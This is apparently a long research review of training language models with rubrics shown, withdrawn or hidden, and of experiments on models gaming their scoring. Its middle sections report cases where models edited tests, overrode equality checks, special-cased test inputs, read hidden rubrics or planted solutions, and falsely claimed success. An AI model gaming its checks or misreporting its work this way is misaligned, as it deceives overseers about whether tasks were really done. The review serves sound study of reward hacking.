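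The first factor phases out the help over time. The constant t₀ sets its midpoint and α sets its steepness, and the main experiments used t₀ = 0.2 and α = 125. The factor therefore stays close to 1 at first, falls from 0.92 to 0.08 between 18% and 22% of the way through training, and then stays near zero. The policy has the rubric for roughly the first fifth of training and trains mostly without it after that.

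The prompt sorts the criteria into points to include and points to avoid. It also instructs the policy not to mention them, warning that revealing access to them "would be considered cheating and is strictly prohibited." Without this instruction, training could reinforce answers that refer to a list the user never sent.

The policy writes its answer with criteria in the prompt, but the update computes each word's probability as if the prompt had held only the question. This pushes the policy to produce the same answer without the criteria. GRPO compares each word's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Zhou and colleagues tried three versions of that comparison, all with the same scaffolding. The scores are for HealthBench-500, a set of 500 HealthBench conversations that they kept out of training.

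| Prompt assumed for the current policy | Prompt assumed for the policy that wrote the answer | HealthBench-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | Question only | 56.4 |
| Question only | Question and criteria | 44.8 |
| Question and criteria | Question and criteria | 45.7 |

The middle version is the mathematically correct way to use answers written with the rubric to train a policy that will work without it. Zhou and colleagues attribute its poor result to noisy updates, because the policy can assign the same word very different probabilities with and without the rubric in the prompt. The last version trains the policy to write well when the rubric is in the prompt. Training with a hidden rubric scored 52.0, so showing the rubric beat hiding it only when the update didn't account for the policy having seen it.

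### The closest comparison of hidden and shown rubrics

Zhou and colleagues also trained a policy with the full rubric in its prompt throughout, following the MeRF approach. Their experiment therefore compares hidden, permanently shown and withdrawn rubrics on the same 4,500 HealthBench conversations. Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards. At test time, no policy had a rubric in its prompt, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers. The table also includes MedQA (a multiple-choice medical exam) and the base model (a version not trained to follow instructions).

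| Rubric during training | HealthBench-500, instruction-tuned | MedQA, instruction-tuned | HealthBench-500, base | MedQA, base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 23.4 | 61.8 | 8.5 | 55.3 |
| Hidden | 52.0 | 62.3 | 42.0 | 48.2 |
| Always shown | 36.8 | 57.9 | 21.7 | 60.3 |
| Shown, then withdrawn | 56.4 | 63.5 | 46.3 | 58.2 |

On HealthBench, the instruction-tuned model scored 15 points lower when the rubric stayed in the prompt throughout training than when it was hidden, and the base model scored 20 points lower. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overreliance on the prompt. That is plausible, but the policy may also have learned little because its answers to each question were too similar. Testing it with the rubric back in the prompt would help separate the two explanations, since a policy that had only become dependent on the rubric should then score very well.

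Results on MedQA were mixed. The base model did best after training with the rubric always in view, and lost 7 points after training with the rubric hidden. The order was reversed for the instruction-tuned model. Always showing the rubric during training didn't damage the base model's ability to pick the right option, whatever it did to the model's open-ended answers.

These scores measure what the policies learned and how well they did without the rubric, but they don't measure gaming. The experiment comes close to testing for gaming because it varies the policy's access to the rubric and uses a different model family for the final grading. However, the tables give only GPT-4.1's score for each policy, without the training grader's score for the same answers or a comparison that uses no rubric.

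Even as a measure of learning, the 4.4-point advantage of withdrawing the rubric over hiding it calls for some caution. Zhou and colleagues chose the withdrawal schedule by comparing settings on HealthBench, the same benchmark used for the headline result, and hidden-rubric training had no equivalent setting to tune. The choice of training grader also made a bigger difference than the scaffolding. The scaffolded policy scored 56.4, but only 48.9 when trained with a cheaper grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though the two graders agreed with human experts almost equally well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 and 0.76). The advantage of withdrawal was larger for two stronger models, though. Qwen3-4B scored 49.6 with a hidden rubric and 56.5 with a withdrawn one, and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53.3 and 61.1.

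Several of their other results support the exploration account. Showing the full rubric for every answer in the group worked less well than showing a different amount for each, and slower withdrawal schedules also did worse. Scaffolding's advantage nearly vanished when the policy first learned from example answers that GPT-4.1 had written with the help of the rubric. After that preparation, the hidden-rubric policy scored 55.5 and the scaffolded one 56.9. For the base model, hiding the rubric scored slightly higher, at 36.5 against 35.4. If scaffolding works by supplying good behavior for training to reinforce, it should matter less once the policy has that behavior from another source.

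Scaffolding also moved the model further from its starting point. Zhou and colleagues compared the probability of each test answer under the trained and untrained models, averaged per word. The trained model made the words more than twice as likely on average in 321 answers after scaffolding, compared with 45 after hidden-rubric training. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model discovered new solutions. Several of the most unusual answers scored much higher than the untrained model's, but the second most unusual scored no better. The measure also can't distinguish better medical reasoning from text written to satisfy the rubric, since both would have been unlikely before training.

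### Two reruns with the opposite result

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on RubricHub. They trained separate policies for writing, chat, health and science, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the grader. They then tested the policies on eight benchmarks without showing them any criteria.

| Average of eight benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
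| Untrained | 47.2 | 57.1 |
| Hidden rubric | 56.2 | 67.2 |
| RuscaRL | 48.2 | 58.9 |

Scaffolding hardly improved on the untrained models, and it scored lower than hidden-rubric training on every benchmark at both model sizes. The worst result was in creative writing, where the 14B model's score fell from 64.9 before training to 42.8. With hidden-rubric training, the model's creative writing score did not change.

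In the two runs whose training curves Hou and colleagues plot, the reward collapsed at around step 100 of 500, as the rubric disappeared from the prompt. It recovered gradually but never returned to its initial level. A fall at that point is unsurprising, because the policy had earned its early rewards while it could read the criteria. Judging by Rezaei and colleagues' figures, removing the rubric could lower the score by 30 points or more even if the policy had lost no ability. The final benchmark scores are better evidence of harm, because both policies answered under the same conditions.

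In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran RuscaRL on a smaller scale. They trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on 2,460 science questions from RubricHub. gpt-oss-120b graded the answers during training, and Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, graded the open-ended test answers. Scaffolding scored lower than the hidden rubric on all four tests, though by much less than in Hou and colleagues' experiment. It scored 69.3 against 69.4 on ResearchQA, a test of long scholarly answers, and 53.1 against 54.9 on held-out RubricHub questions. It trailed by about 3 points on each of the other two tests, which contain only 100 and 198 questions. The medical experiment with physicians' consensus criteria, which also used RubricHub, had found practically no difference between the two methods.

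The gain from scaffolding appeared when Zhou and colleagues trained on HealthBench but not in any of the three experiments on RubricHub. One possible reason is rubric length. The rubrics in Zhou and colleagues' medical runs averaged 11.5 criteria, while RubricHub's medical rubrics average more than 30. Hou and colleagues suspect that such a long list distracts the policy from what the user asked. Training settings also differed in Hou and colleagues' rerun, where the scaffolded policy incurred a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model and the hidden-rubric policy did not. Researchers at the carmaker Li Auto worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation.

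Hou and colleagues object mainly to putting aided and unaided answers in the same group. Suppose the policy's unaided answers usually score 0.40 and its aided ones 0.80. An unaided answer that scores 0.55 is unusually good, but it falls below the group's average, so GRPO makes it less likely. In RuscaRL's early groups, seven of the eight answers are written with at least some of the criteria in the prompt. The update therefore tends to discourage the only answer written without any criteria, as answers are at test time.

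### Showing only what the policy keeps missing

RISE-RL keeps the two kinds of answers apart. The policy first writes eight answers from the question alone, and GRPO learns from them as usual. The method then ranks the criteria by

priority = weight × number of answers that missed the criterion

and picks the top five. Take the feverish child again. If seven of eight answers leave out the warning about cold remedies, which has weight 3, its priority is 21. If two leave out the signs that call for urgent care, with weight 5, their priority is 10. The warning about cold remedies therefore comes first, although it carries less weight.

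The policy then writes eight more answers with the selected criteria added to the end of the question. The grader scores these on the whole rubric, and the method discards any that don't beat the average unaided answer. From the rest, the policy learns by imitation, with the criteria removed from the prompt. If p is the current probability of a word given the question alone, the strength of the push toward that word is proportional to

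γ / (p + γ), with γ = 0.1

A word with a probability of 1% gets a factor of 0.91, and one with a probability of 90% gets 0.10, so the policy learns mostly from words it would not have written by itself. The average that GRPO uses as a baseline for the unaided answers excludes the aided ones.

This selective method averaged 70.5 at 14B and 57.5 at 4B, compared with 67.2 and 56.2 for the hidden rubric. Some of the advantage came from extra computation, because its policy writes twice as many answers early on. In the 4B writing runs, its lead shrank from 2.3 points to 1.2 when the hidden-rubric policy trained for about as many hours.

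Hou and colleagues then tried showing the policy one, five, ten or all of the missed criteria. Showing five gave the best results on both writing benchmarks. They argue that a single criterion may only reflect a grading mistake, while a long list brings in minor and competing demands. The choice of criteria also mattered. In science, the average score was 63.1 when they used the ranking above, 60.5 when they picked the five most heavily weighted criteria, and 59.5 when they picked five at random.

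They also varied when the help stopped, using the 14B model and medical questions.

| Help stops at | HealthBench | Average of three medical benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help given (hidden rubric) | 57.9 | 70.9 |
| Step 20 | 58.5 | 72.0 |
| Step 40 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Step 60 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Step 100 | 59.2 | 72.0 |
| Never | 56.0 | 71.1 |

In RISE-RL, showing the criteria until the end of training lowered the HealthBench score by 2 points compared with never showing them, while the loss in Zhou and colleagues' experiment was 15 points. The experiments used different models and data, but they also differed in how much the model practiced without criteria. A policy in RISE-RL always writes half of its answers without them, so it can't come to rely on them completely.

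The filter doesn't prevent gaming. It keeps an aided answer if the training grader scores it above the unaided average, and an answer that only mentions the five criteria in passing can meet that threshold as easily as one that addresses them properly. If the grader gives credit for these mentions, the policy learns to make them without the rubric in the prompt.

Huang and colleagues tie the help more directly to need. They group the criteria into broader skills, such as comparing alternatives or assessing evidence, and test the policy on each question before every update. If its weakest skill falls below a threshold and few of its answers earn credit for that skill, the policy gets guidance on it for four of its next eight answers. The guidance stops once those conditions no longer hold. The policy trained this way beat the hidden-rubric one by about 2 points on three tests and by 0.1 on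 the fourth, RubricHub. How much the guidance contributed is unclear. Removing it cut the score on 128 development questions from 55.4 to 48.4, but ordinary hidden-rubric training scored 54.3 on the same questions. The rest of the method evidently works badly without the guidance, so the 7-point drop is a poor estimate of what guidance would add to ordinary training.

Bi and colleagues provide the evidence least open to doubts about grading, because most of their tests have known answers. In their method, RGR-GRPO, the policy writes seven answers from the question alone. If the best one fails any criteria, the policy receives that answer and the criteria it failed, then writes an improved version as the group's eighth answer. If the best one meets every criterion, the policy writes the eighth from the question alone too. As in RuscaRL, the update treats the rewritten answer as a response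 to the question alone, but here only that answer has had help.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this averaged 55.8 across 12 mathematics, science and general benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for a hidden rubric. The 3B model's average rose from 43.6 to 45.5. Padding an answer doesn't raise a multiple-choice or numerical score, so these gains probably reflect better reasoning, although Bi and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which somewhat inflates every method's score. When they removed the check for a perfect answer, so that the 7B policy received rewriting help whether or not it needed it, the average fell to 53.8, almost the same as with the hidden rubric.

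## What models do when they can see how a task is scored

Most of the training experiments removed the rubric before testing the model, but models in use can often see how they are scored. A coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, may find the tests in the same folder as the program it has to fix. Gaming is also easier to prove in code than in medical advice, because researchers can check a program's output against the instructions. Most experiments that vary what a model can see therefore come from coding and games.

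### The criterion, the scoring code and the expected answer

A model may see the criterion in words, the code that computes the score, or the expected answer, and each gives it a different way to get a score it hasn't earned. In the rubric for the feverish child, the criterion about warning signs reveals which topic earns credit. The model can then list real signs or write something vague that a lenient grader will accept.

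Now suppose a program awards the points for the dose and accepts any number followed by "mg". A model that reads the program can see that 2,400 mg would score as well as 240 mg, which it couldn't learn from the criterion. If the model can also edit files, it can rewrite the program to give every answer full marks.

If the model copies the expected answer, "about 240 mg", the parent still gets the right dose, but the score no longer measures whether the model can work out the dose for a child of a different weight.

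These kinds of access often come together. A mark scheme contains the criteria and many of the expected answers, and a test file is scoring code that usually lists the expected output for each input.

### METR's comparison of two sets of tasks

In June 2025, the evaluation group METR published an early comparison, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed every run.

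On RE-Bench, the model could see the entire scoring function. METR suggested that this made the function easier to bypass and might have given the model the idea of bypassing it. In one run, METR asked o3 for a fast program, whose output the scorer would compare with a known correct answer. o3's code searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled a step needed to measure the time. In another run, o3 redefined the equality check so that every comparison returned true. The model seemed to know that this was wrong, because when METR asked it ten times whether the first plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time.

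METR also suggested that the gap might exist because RE-Bench tasks are harder or because they use different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). The scoring and the search for gaming also differed. HCAST scores are capped at 1, and many are pass or fail, so a model can't get an impossibly high score. METR's staff read every RE-Bench run in the three task families where high-scoring runs had shown gaming, but relied on another model to flag suspicious HCAST runs. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of a different model, each missed cases that the other caught. Some of the 43-fold difference may therefore come from how METR looked for gaming.

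Difficulty alone can raise the rate of gaming. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty and kept the available exploits the same. In the word game Wordle, for example, they cut the number of guesses from six to two. Most models gamed more as the puzzles got harder. So METR's comparison can't show how much of the gap came from seeing the scoring function.

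Later models have also searched for scoring information that developers tried to hide. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several cases. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the tasks in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. Other agents have found published solutions online.

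It isn't clear that more capable models game more often. Two of the studies Rogero cites found that they generally do, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. A third found less gaming among more capable models.

### Changing what a model can see within the same task

Comparing the same tasks under different levels of access removes most of the doubts about METR's figures. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing coding tasks and altered their tests to contradict the written instructions. If the correct output was 2, for instance, an altered test would accept only 3. They told the models to follow the written instructions, so any pass was evidence of gaming. Among tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed expected value and 54% of those with an added test that contradicted an existing one.

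By default, the models could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues also tried making the tests read-only and hiding them.

- Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to near zero. It also lowered the models' performance on the original, solvable tasks.
- Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the models from passing by editing them. Claude Opus 4.1 gamed much less under this setting, because editing tests was its main method.

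A model with read-only access could still write code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected value, which programmers call special-casing. It could also return an object that counted as equal to anything, or count how many times the test had called the function and change the result accordingly. The OpenAI models used a wider mix of these methods than the Claude models did.

The near-zero rate for hidden tests partly follows from the design. To pass, a model must produce a particular wrong output, which it has little chance of guessing without seeing the test. The experiment shows that hiding the tests removes the opportunity to game them, but not whether the models would have used it. The loss on solvable tasks shows that hiding the tests also removes useful information. Tests specify what the program should do, just as criteria specify what a policy should include.

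With the tests still visible and editable, the wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one instructing it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the tasks based on real bugs, a strict prompt made less difference, lowering GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end the task and flag it for a person then reduced the rate to 9%.

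METR had found that asking models not to cheat had little effect. On one RE-Bench task, o3 planned to game the scoring in 80% of 20 runs, and the rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat". One possible reason Zhong and colleagues got a different result is that they gave their models an acceptable alternative to passing, while METR only forbade the shortcut.

Roth and colleagues put the solution to a Wordle game in a file and varied how hard the file was to find. They ran each of five models 30 times at each of six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the model had to list the contents of its own folder, and at the hardest it had to search a crowded set of folders and decrypt the file. Gaming fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file only at the easiest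 level, where they did so in every run.

At the easiest level, a model might reasonably have taken the file for a hint, because the prompt mentioned it and didn't forbid opening it. At the other levels a model had to look around for the answer, although Roth and colleagues note that even there it may have opened files out of curiosity.

They also compared access to answers with access to code. In a wider test, 12 models read a planted solution in 12.7% of runs on average, but exploited a bug in the game's visible source code in 34.8%. Only Grok 4.1 Fast read the solution more often than it exploited the bug. But the two averages cover different games, and a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident. The solution was also inside a subfolder while the source code was in the open, so the difference may have more to do with how easy each exploit was to find than with a preference for code over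 answers.

Seeing the tests doesn't by itself make a model game them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checked it in another. The models could read and edit both files, and reinforcement learning rewarded them whenever the check passed. A separate measure, not used in training, recorded whether the arithmetic was right. Of eight models trained this way, only two learned to game the check, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

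The result changed when the models were first trained on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which happened to show gaming. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gamed more than 96% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the gaming examples and repeated the training, gaming stayed near zero. The model could see and edit the same files in both cases, so the difference came from the earlier training on examples.

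Some of the trained models also gamed tests on other programming problems. The researchers showed each model up to three tests, hid the rest, and looked for solutions that passed the visible tests by copying their values or returning a fixed result. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, these rose from 4% to 41% of the solutions that passed. The hidden tests helped the researchers recognize gaming, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of showing tests because it had no condition with every test hidden.

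### When stating the criterion prevents false claims

In one experiment, telling a model what counted as success sharply reduced its wrong claims. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had the model GLM-5.2 play a text adventure with a limited number of moves. The player completed the quest by naming the right site together with a secret token, which automatically ended the game as a win. A player who stopped before that had to declare the quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. Any declaration of "complete" was therefore false, and no grader had to judge it.

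In the hidden condition, the player wasn't told what counted as completing a quest. In the other, Bronder added one sentence to the opening message, explaining the rule about the site and the token and noting that "a halt declaring completion does not itself complete anything." Both groups played the same six solvable maps.

| Outcome | Criterion hidden | Criterion disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
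| Valid games | 59 | 58 |
| Games in which the player tried to name the site and token | 4 | 42 |
| Games that ended with the player's own verdict | 43 | 10 |
| False verdicts | 18 | 0 |
| Wins | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the false verdicts were claims of success. Disclosing the rule reduced them partly because most players who knew it kept trying combinations instead of stopping to give a verdict. Among games that did end with a verdict, 18 of 43 verdicts were false when the rule was hidden, compared with 0 of 10 when it was disclosed. If chance alone had determined which of those 53 verdicts were false, all 18 would have fallen in the hidden group about 1% of the time. But ten games is a small sample, and repeated games on six maps aren't fully independent.

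A hidden criterion can produce false claims without any intent to deceive. The player has to report whether it has finished without knowing what counts as finishing, so it has to rely on its own idea. In a later series of games, players most often made a false claim after reaching a place that a character had described as the goal. More time to explore didn't reliably help. On maps where the goal was two steps away, false claims rose from 1 game in 10 to 4 and then 6 as the spare budget grew, though they stayed low on maps with more distant goals. A player that knows the rule can test its belief that it has finished by naming the site and token.

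Which verdicts the player could give also mattered. In an earlier series, it could only declare the quest complete or unreachable, and it gave one of those verdicts in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added "incomplete" as an option and reran the same maps, the number fell to 7 of 40. GPT-5 responded similarly when it had the option of flagging a task for a person.

Bronder tested only one player model in one invented world, and doesn't expect the size of the effect to hold elsewhere. The model never completed the quest, with or without disclosure. The more important limitation for rubrics is that a player could satisfy the disclosed criterion only by succeeding. A lenient grader may give credit for a sentence that only sounds like success, but such a sentence earned nothing in this test.

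Models behave differently when the prompt reveals a flaw in the scoring. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told models that a grader would give the most points to a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In another setting, a model had to complete several written tasks, but one of the files was empty. The prompt explained that the check would look only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and invented a summary of an article it had never received.

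Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed the scoring at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased gaming by 32% to 170% in all four pairs of models they compared before and after the training. They did not run the same tasks with the scoring rule withheld, so their results show that describing the rule in words can be enough for models to game it, but not how much the description adds.

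A model can also act on beliefs about the grader that don't appear in the prompt, and leaving out the rubric doesn't remove them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used further training to change what models believed graders, users and others prefer. In one test, they varied who was supposed to like a particular style of Python code. A model they had trained to please the grader switched to whichever style it believed the grader preferred. Rogero reports that they also found o3 increasingly favored the grader over people as its training progressed.

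### How much an edited answer can gain

Two studies measured how much higher answers can score when a model can see the rubric while writing or editing them. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested reusable rubrics, which consist of general standards. In 46.4% of attempts, the answer scored at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion even though a second model, which wasn't shown the score, found that the answer violated the criterion's intent. Human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the second model's findings, so the share that humans would confirm may be closer to a third.

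After the researchers revised the criteria to close loopholes, the rate fell to 36.0%. Accepting less agreement between graders lowered it to 29.9%. Rubrics from five other sources ranged from about 30% to 52%. Roy and colleagues suspect that their own criteria were specific enough to show models exactly what to aim for. However, a short list of broad principles had the highest rate, so vague criteria don't prevent gaming either.

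In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of knowing the rubric with that of knowing a reference answer. They started with pairs of answers, one better than the other, and had a model edit the worse one using either the rubric or the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each grader still ranked correctly. The grader saw the same rubric or reference answer before and after the edit.

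| Grader | Reference answer: before | Reference answer: after | Rubric: before | Rubric: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.8 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 | 58.1 | 69.8 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 72.6 | 61.0 | 70.3 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 69.3 |
| o4-mini | 76.3 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 71.1 |

Edits based on the reference answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points, compared with 2 to 7 for edits based on the rubric. In a separate test on creative writing, edits based on the rubric raised the score noticeably in 15% to 38% of cases, and edits based on a reference story did so in 12% to 53%, depending on the grader and the kind of edit. Scores for unedited stories also rose noticeably in 4% to 19% of cases because graders are inconsistent.

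Li and colleagues limited the edits to preserve the original meaning, but a model that can see the correct answer may still fix a real mistake while imitating that answer, in which case some of the rise in score would be deserved. Neither study compared these answers with ones written to score highly without the rubric, so they show how much a writer with the rubric can gain but not how much of that gain depends on seeing it.

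### From tests to written rubrics

A rubric in a policy's prompt most closely resembles a read-only test file. The policy can't change the rubric, so it can't do anything directly equivalent to rewriting the scoring code, as some models have done. But it can still special-case its answer by recommending 240 mg because that dose is in the rubric, much as a program can return 3 because a visible test expects 3.

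Coding experiments may exaggerate the risk that a model will game a rubric it can see, because ImpossibleBench deliberately leaves no honest way to pass. A good answer can earn most of the points on an ordinary rubric, so a policy that can do the work gains less from gaming. On the other hand, gaming a written criterion can take much less skill than gaming a test, because graders are often more lenient than a typical test, which accepts only an exact output.

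Most of these experiments also tested models whose weights didn't change during the task. A model in training gets repeated practice at whatever earns points. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning turned a habit that appeared in about 1% of the examples into one the model used almost every time. A low rate of gaming in a model that sees a rubric once is therefore weak evidence about a model that sees rubrics throughout training.

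Gaming is most clearly linked to access to tests that a model can edit or answers that it can copy. Written criteria can reduce false claims when they accurately describe success, as in the text adventure, but can encourage gaming when they reveal a flaw in the scoring. A full rubric may do both. In the feverish-child example, "Names warning signs that call for urgent care" accurately describes part of a good answer, but showing a policy all five criteria can also reveal that none of them penalizes recommending a cold bath or writing three pages. Showing only the criteria that the policy repeatedly fails to meet, as Hou and colleagues did in training, would reveal less about what the rubric leaves out.

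## Showing the rubric to a teacher copy and not to the policy

A policy can learn from a rubric without seeing it. A copy of the model, called the teacher, reads the rubric, and training moves the policy's word-by-word predictions toward the teacher's. No grader scores the answers, so the policy can't exploit a grader's mistakes, but it can still pick up any habits the teacher has when given a rubric.

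### Learning from information that will be missing later

Vapnik and Vashist described learning with privileged information in 2009. Suppose a program must recognize tumors in images. Each training image can come with a pathologist's description, but in use the program will have only the image. Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that in Vapnik and Vashist's approach, the program never uses the description in its final decision. The description only helps identify difficult training examples, so that the program doesn't distort its rule to fit them.

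Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, joined this idea with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions. They first train a teacher on the privileged descriptions and the right answers. The teacher then produces a soft label for each example:

sᵢ = σ(f(xᵢ*) / T)

Here xᵢ* is the privileged description, f(xᵢ*) is the teacher's raw output, σ turns that output into probabilities, and a higher temperature T spreads the probabilities more evenly. Finally, a student that has only the ordinary inputs learns from both these soft labels and the right answers. In ordinary distillation, a large teacher trains a small student on the same inputs. Lopez-Paz's thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), points out that a teacher with privileged information can be simpler than the student, because its advantage comes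 from better inputs.

In January 2026, Zhao, Xie and colleagues applied this to language models in on-policy self-distillation. The teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a worked solution to the mathematics problem. "On-policy" means that the student trains on answers it wrote itself. A model trained only to copy finished solutions learns to continue flawless text, and can go wrong after its own first mistake. During training, the teacher reads the student's answer in a single pass and gives its own probabilities for the next word at every position, without writing anything itself. According to Robert and Qader, one update takes about twice as long as a GRPO update, but the method needs only one short answer per problem where GRPO used eight long ones.

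OpenAI had already used a related arrangement in deliberative alignment, published in December 2024. OpenAI put its written safety rules in a model's prompt and had the model answer sensitive requests, and a grader that also had the rules selected the good answers. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the selected reasoning and answers. During the later reinforcement learning, the grader still had the rules but the model did not. Because these rules are general standards, a model can memorize them and recall the relevant ones for a new request, but it can't do that with a mark scheme, which is different for every question.

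### Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation step by step

Rezaei and colleagues replaced the worked solution with a rubric. They call the policy the student, and each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes one answer to the question, without the rubric.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the untrained model, receives the question and a numbered list of criteria. Its prompt ends with an instruction to address them "naturally without explicitly referencing them."
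3. The teacher reads the policy's answer and computes, at each position, how probable every possible next word is.
4. The update moves the policy's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change.

Let pₜ be the policy's probabilities for word t, given the question and the answer so far. Let qₜ be the teacher's, given the question, the rubric and the same partial answer. For an answer of n words, the loss is

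L = (1/n) Σ D(pₜ, qₜ)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum over all words v of p(v) log(p(v) / m(v)). D is zero when the policy and the teacher agree completely. Rezaei and colleagues also cap the divergence so that a few large disagreements can't dominate the update.

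In the question about the feverish child, suppose the policy has given the dose and is about to start a new sentence. It gives a 2% probability to "Some," the first word of a warning that some cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The teacher gives that word 40% because the warning is in the rubric. The distillation update makes "Some" more likely even if the policy wrote a different word. GRPO can't do this, because it reinforces only what appears in the sampled answers. Distillation therefore avoids the exploration bottleneck without putting criteria in the policy's prompt.

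The two methods also treat unlisted faults differently. GRPO reinforces the whole padded answer, including the cold bath advice. The rubric doesn't mention cold baths, so reading it should hardly change the teacher's probability for that advice, and distillation should do little to push the policy toward or away from it. This is some reason to expect less gaming from distillation, but it assumes that reading a long list of criteria doesn't make the teacher wordier or less careful in general.

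### Scores, length and false claims

Rezaei and colleagues trained four models on RubricHub with each method. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for GRPO, and GPT-5.4 graded the final answers from both methods. No policy had a rubric in its prompt during training or testing. The table shows the medical results.

| Model | RubricHub: untrained | GRPO | Distillation | HealthBench: untrained | GRPO | Distillation |
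| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 19.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 | 19.3 | 24.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.1 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 34.5 | 39.8 | 42.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.1 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 42.2 |

Averaged over both medical tests, distillation gained 6.1 points and GRPO 5.9. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5. Rezaei and colleagues treat the two methods as equal, since they ran most settings only once. But in medicine, distillation gained more on held-out RubricHub questions (8.8 points against 7.1), and GRPO gained more on HealthBench (4.8 against 3.4), whose criteria come from physicians. So a larger share of distillation's gain than of GRPO's was on the kind of rubric used in training. There was no such split in science.

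Distillation needed no grading calls, while GRPO needed about a million in medicine and 1.6 million in science over five passes through the data. But distillation recovered only about 20% of the rubric-conditioning gap in medicine and 11% in science, so most of the teacher's improvement from seeing the rubric didn't transfer to the policy.

For the two Qwen-2.5 models, GRPO's answers were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as distillation's at each run's best checkpoint, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long by the end of training. The Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, didn't follow this pattern. In science, GRPO made their output shorter than before training, while distillation made it somewhat longer.

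Rezaei and colleagues then checked whether the longer answers were also less accurate. They took Qwen-2.5-7B's answers to 300 HealthBench conversations and had GPT-5.4 extract every checkable factual claim. In a second call, GPT-5.4 judged each claim correct, incorrect or fabricated, relying on its own medical knowledge without a web search.

| | Untrained | After GRPO | After distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
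| Claims per answer | 15.8 | 38.4 | 25.8 |
| False claims per answer | 4.8 | 17.3 | 9.1 |
| Share of claims that were false | 30.5% | 45.1% | 35.1% |

GRPO's answers had more correct claims than distillation's, about 21 to 17, but nearly twice as many false ones. About 55% of the net increase in claims was false after GRPO, compared with about 42% after distillation. Distillation therefore reduced the problem of added false claims but didn't remove it. A teacher that reads the rubric item "names warning signs" tends to write some, and a small model may get them wrong.

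This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the policy the rubric, because the policy wrote without it under both methods. The methods differed in whether a grader or a teacher read the rubric, and in their objectives. GRPO keeps training the policy toward a higher score, while distillation stops changing the policy once it matches a frozen teacher. GRPO's reward also came from a grader that Mahmoud and colleagues found unreliable.

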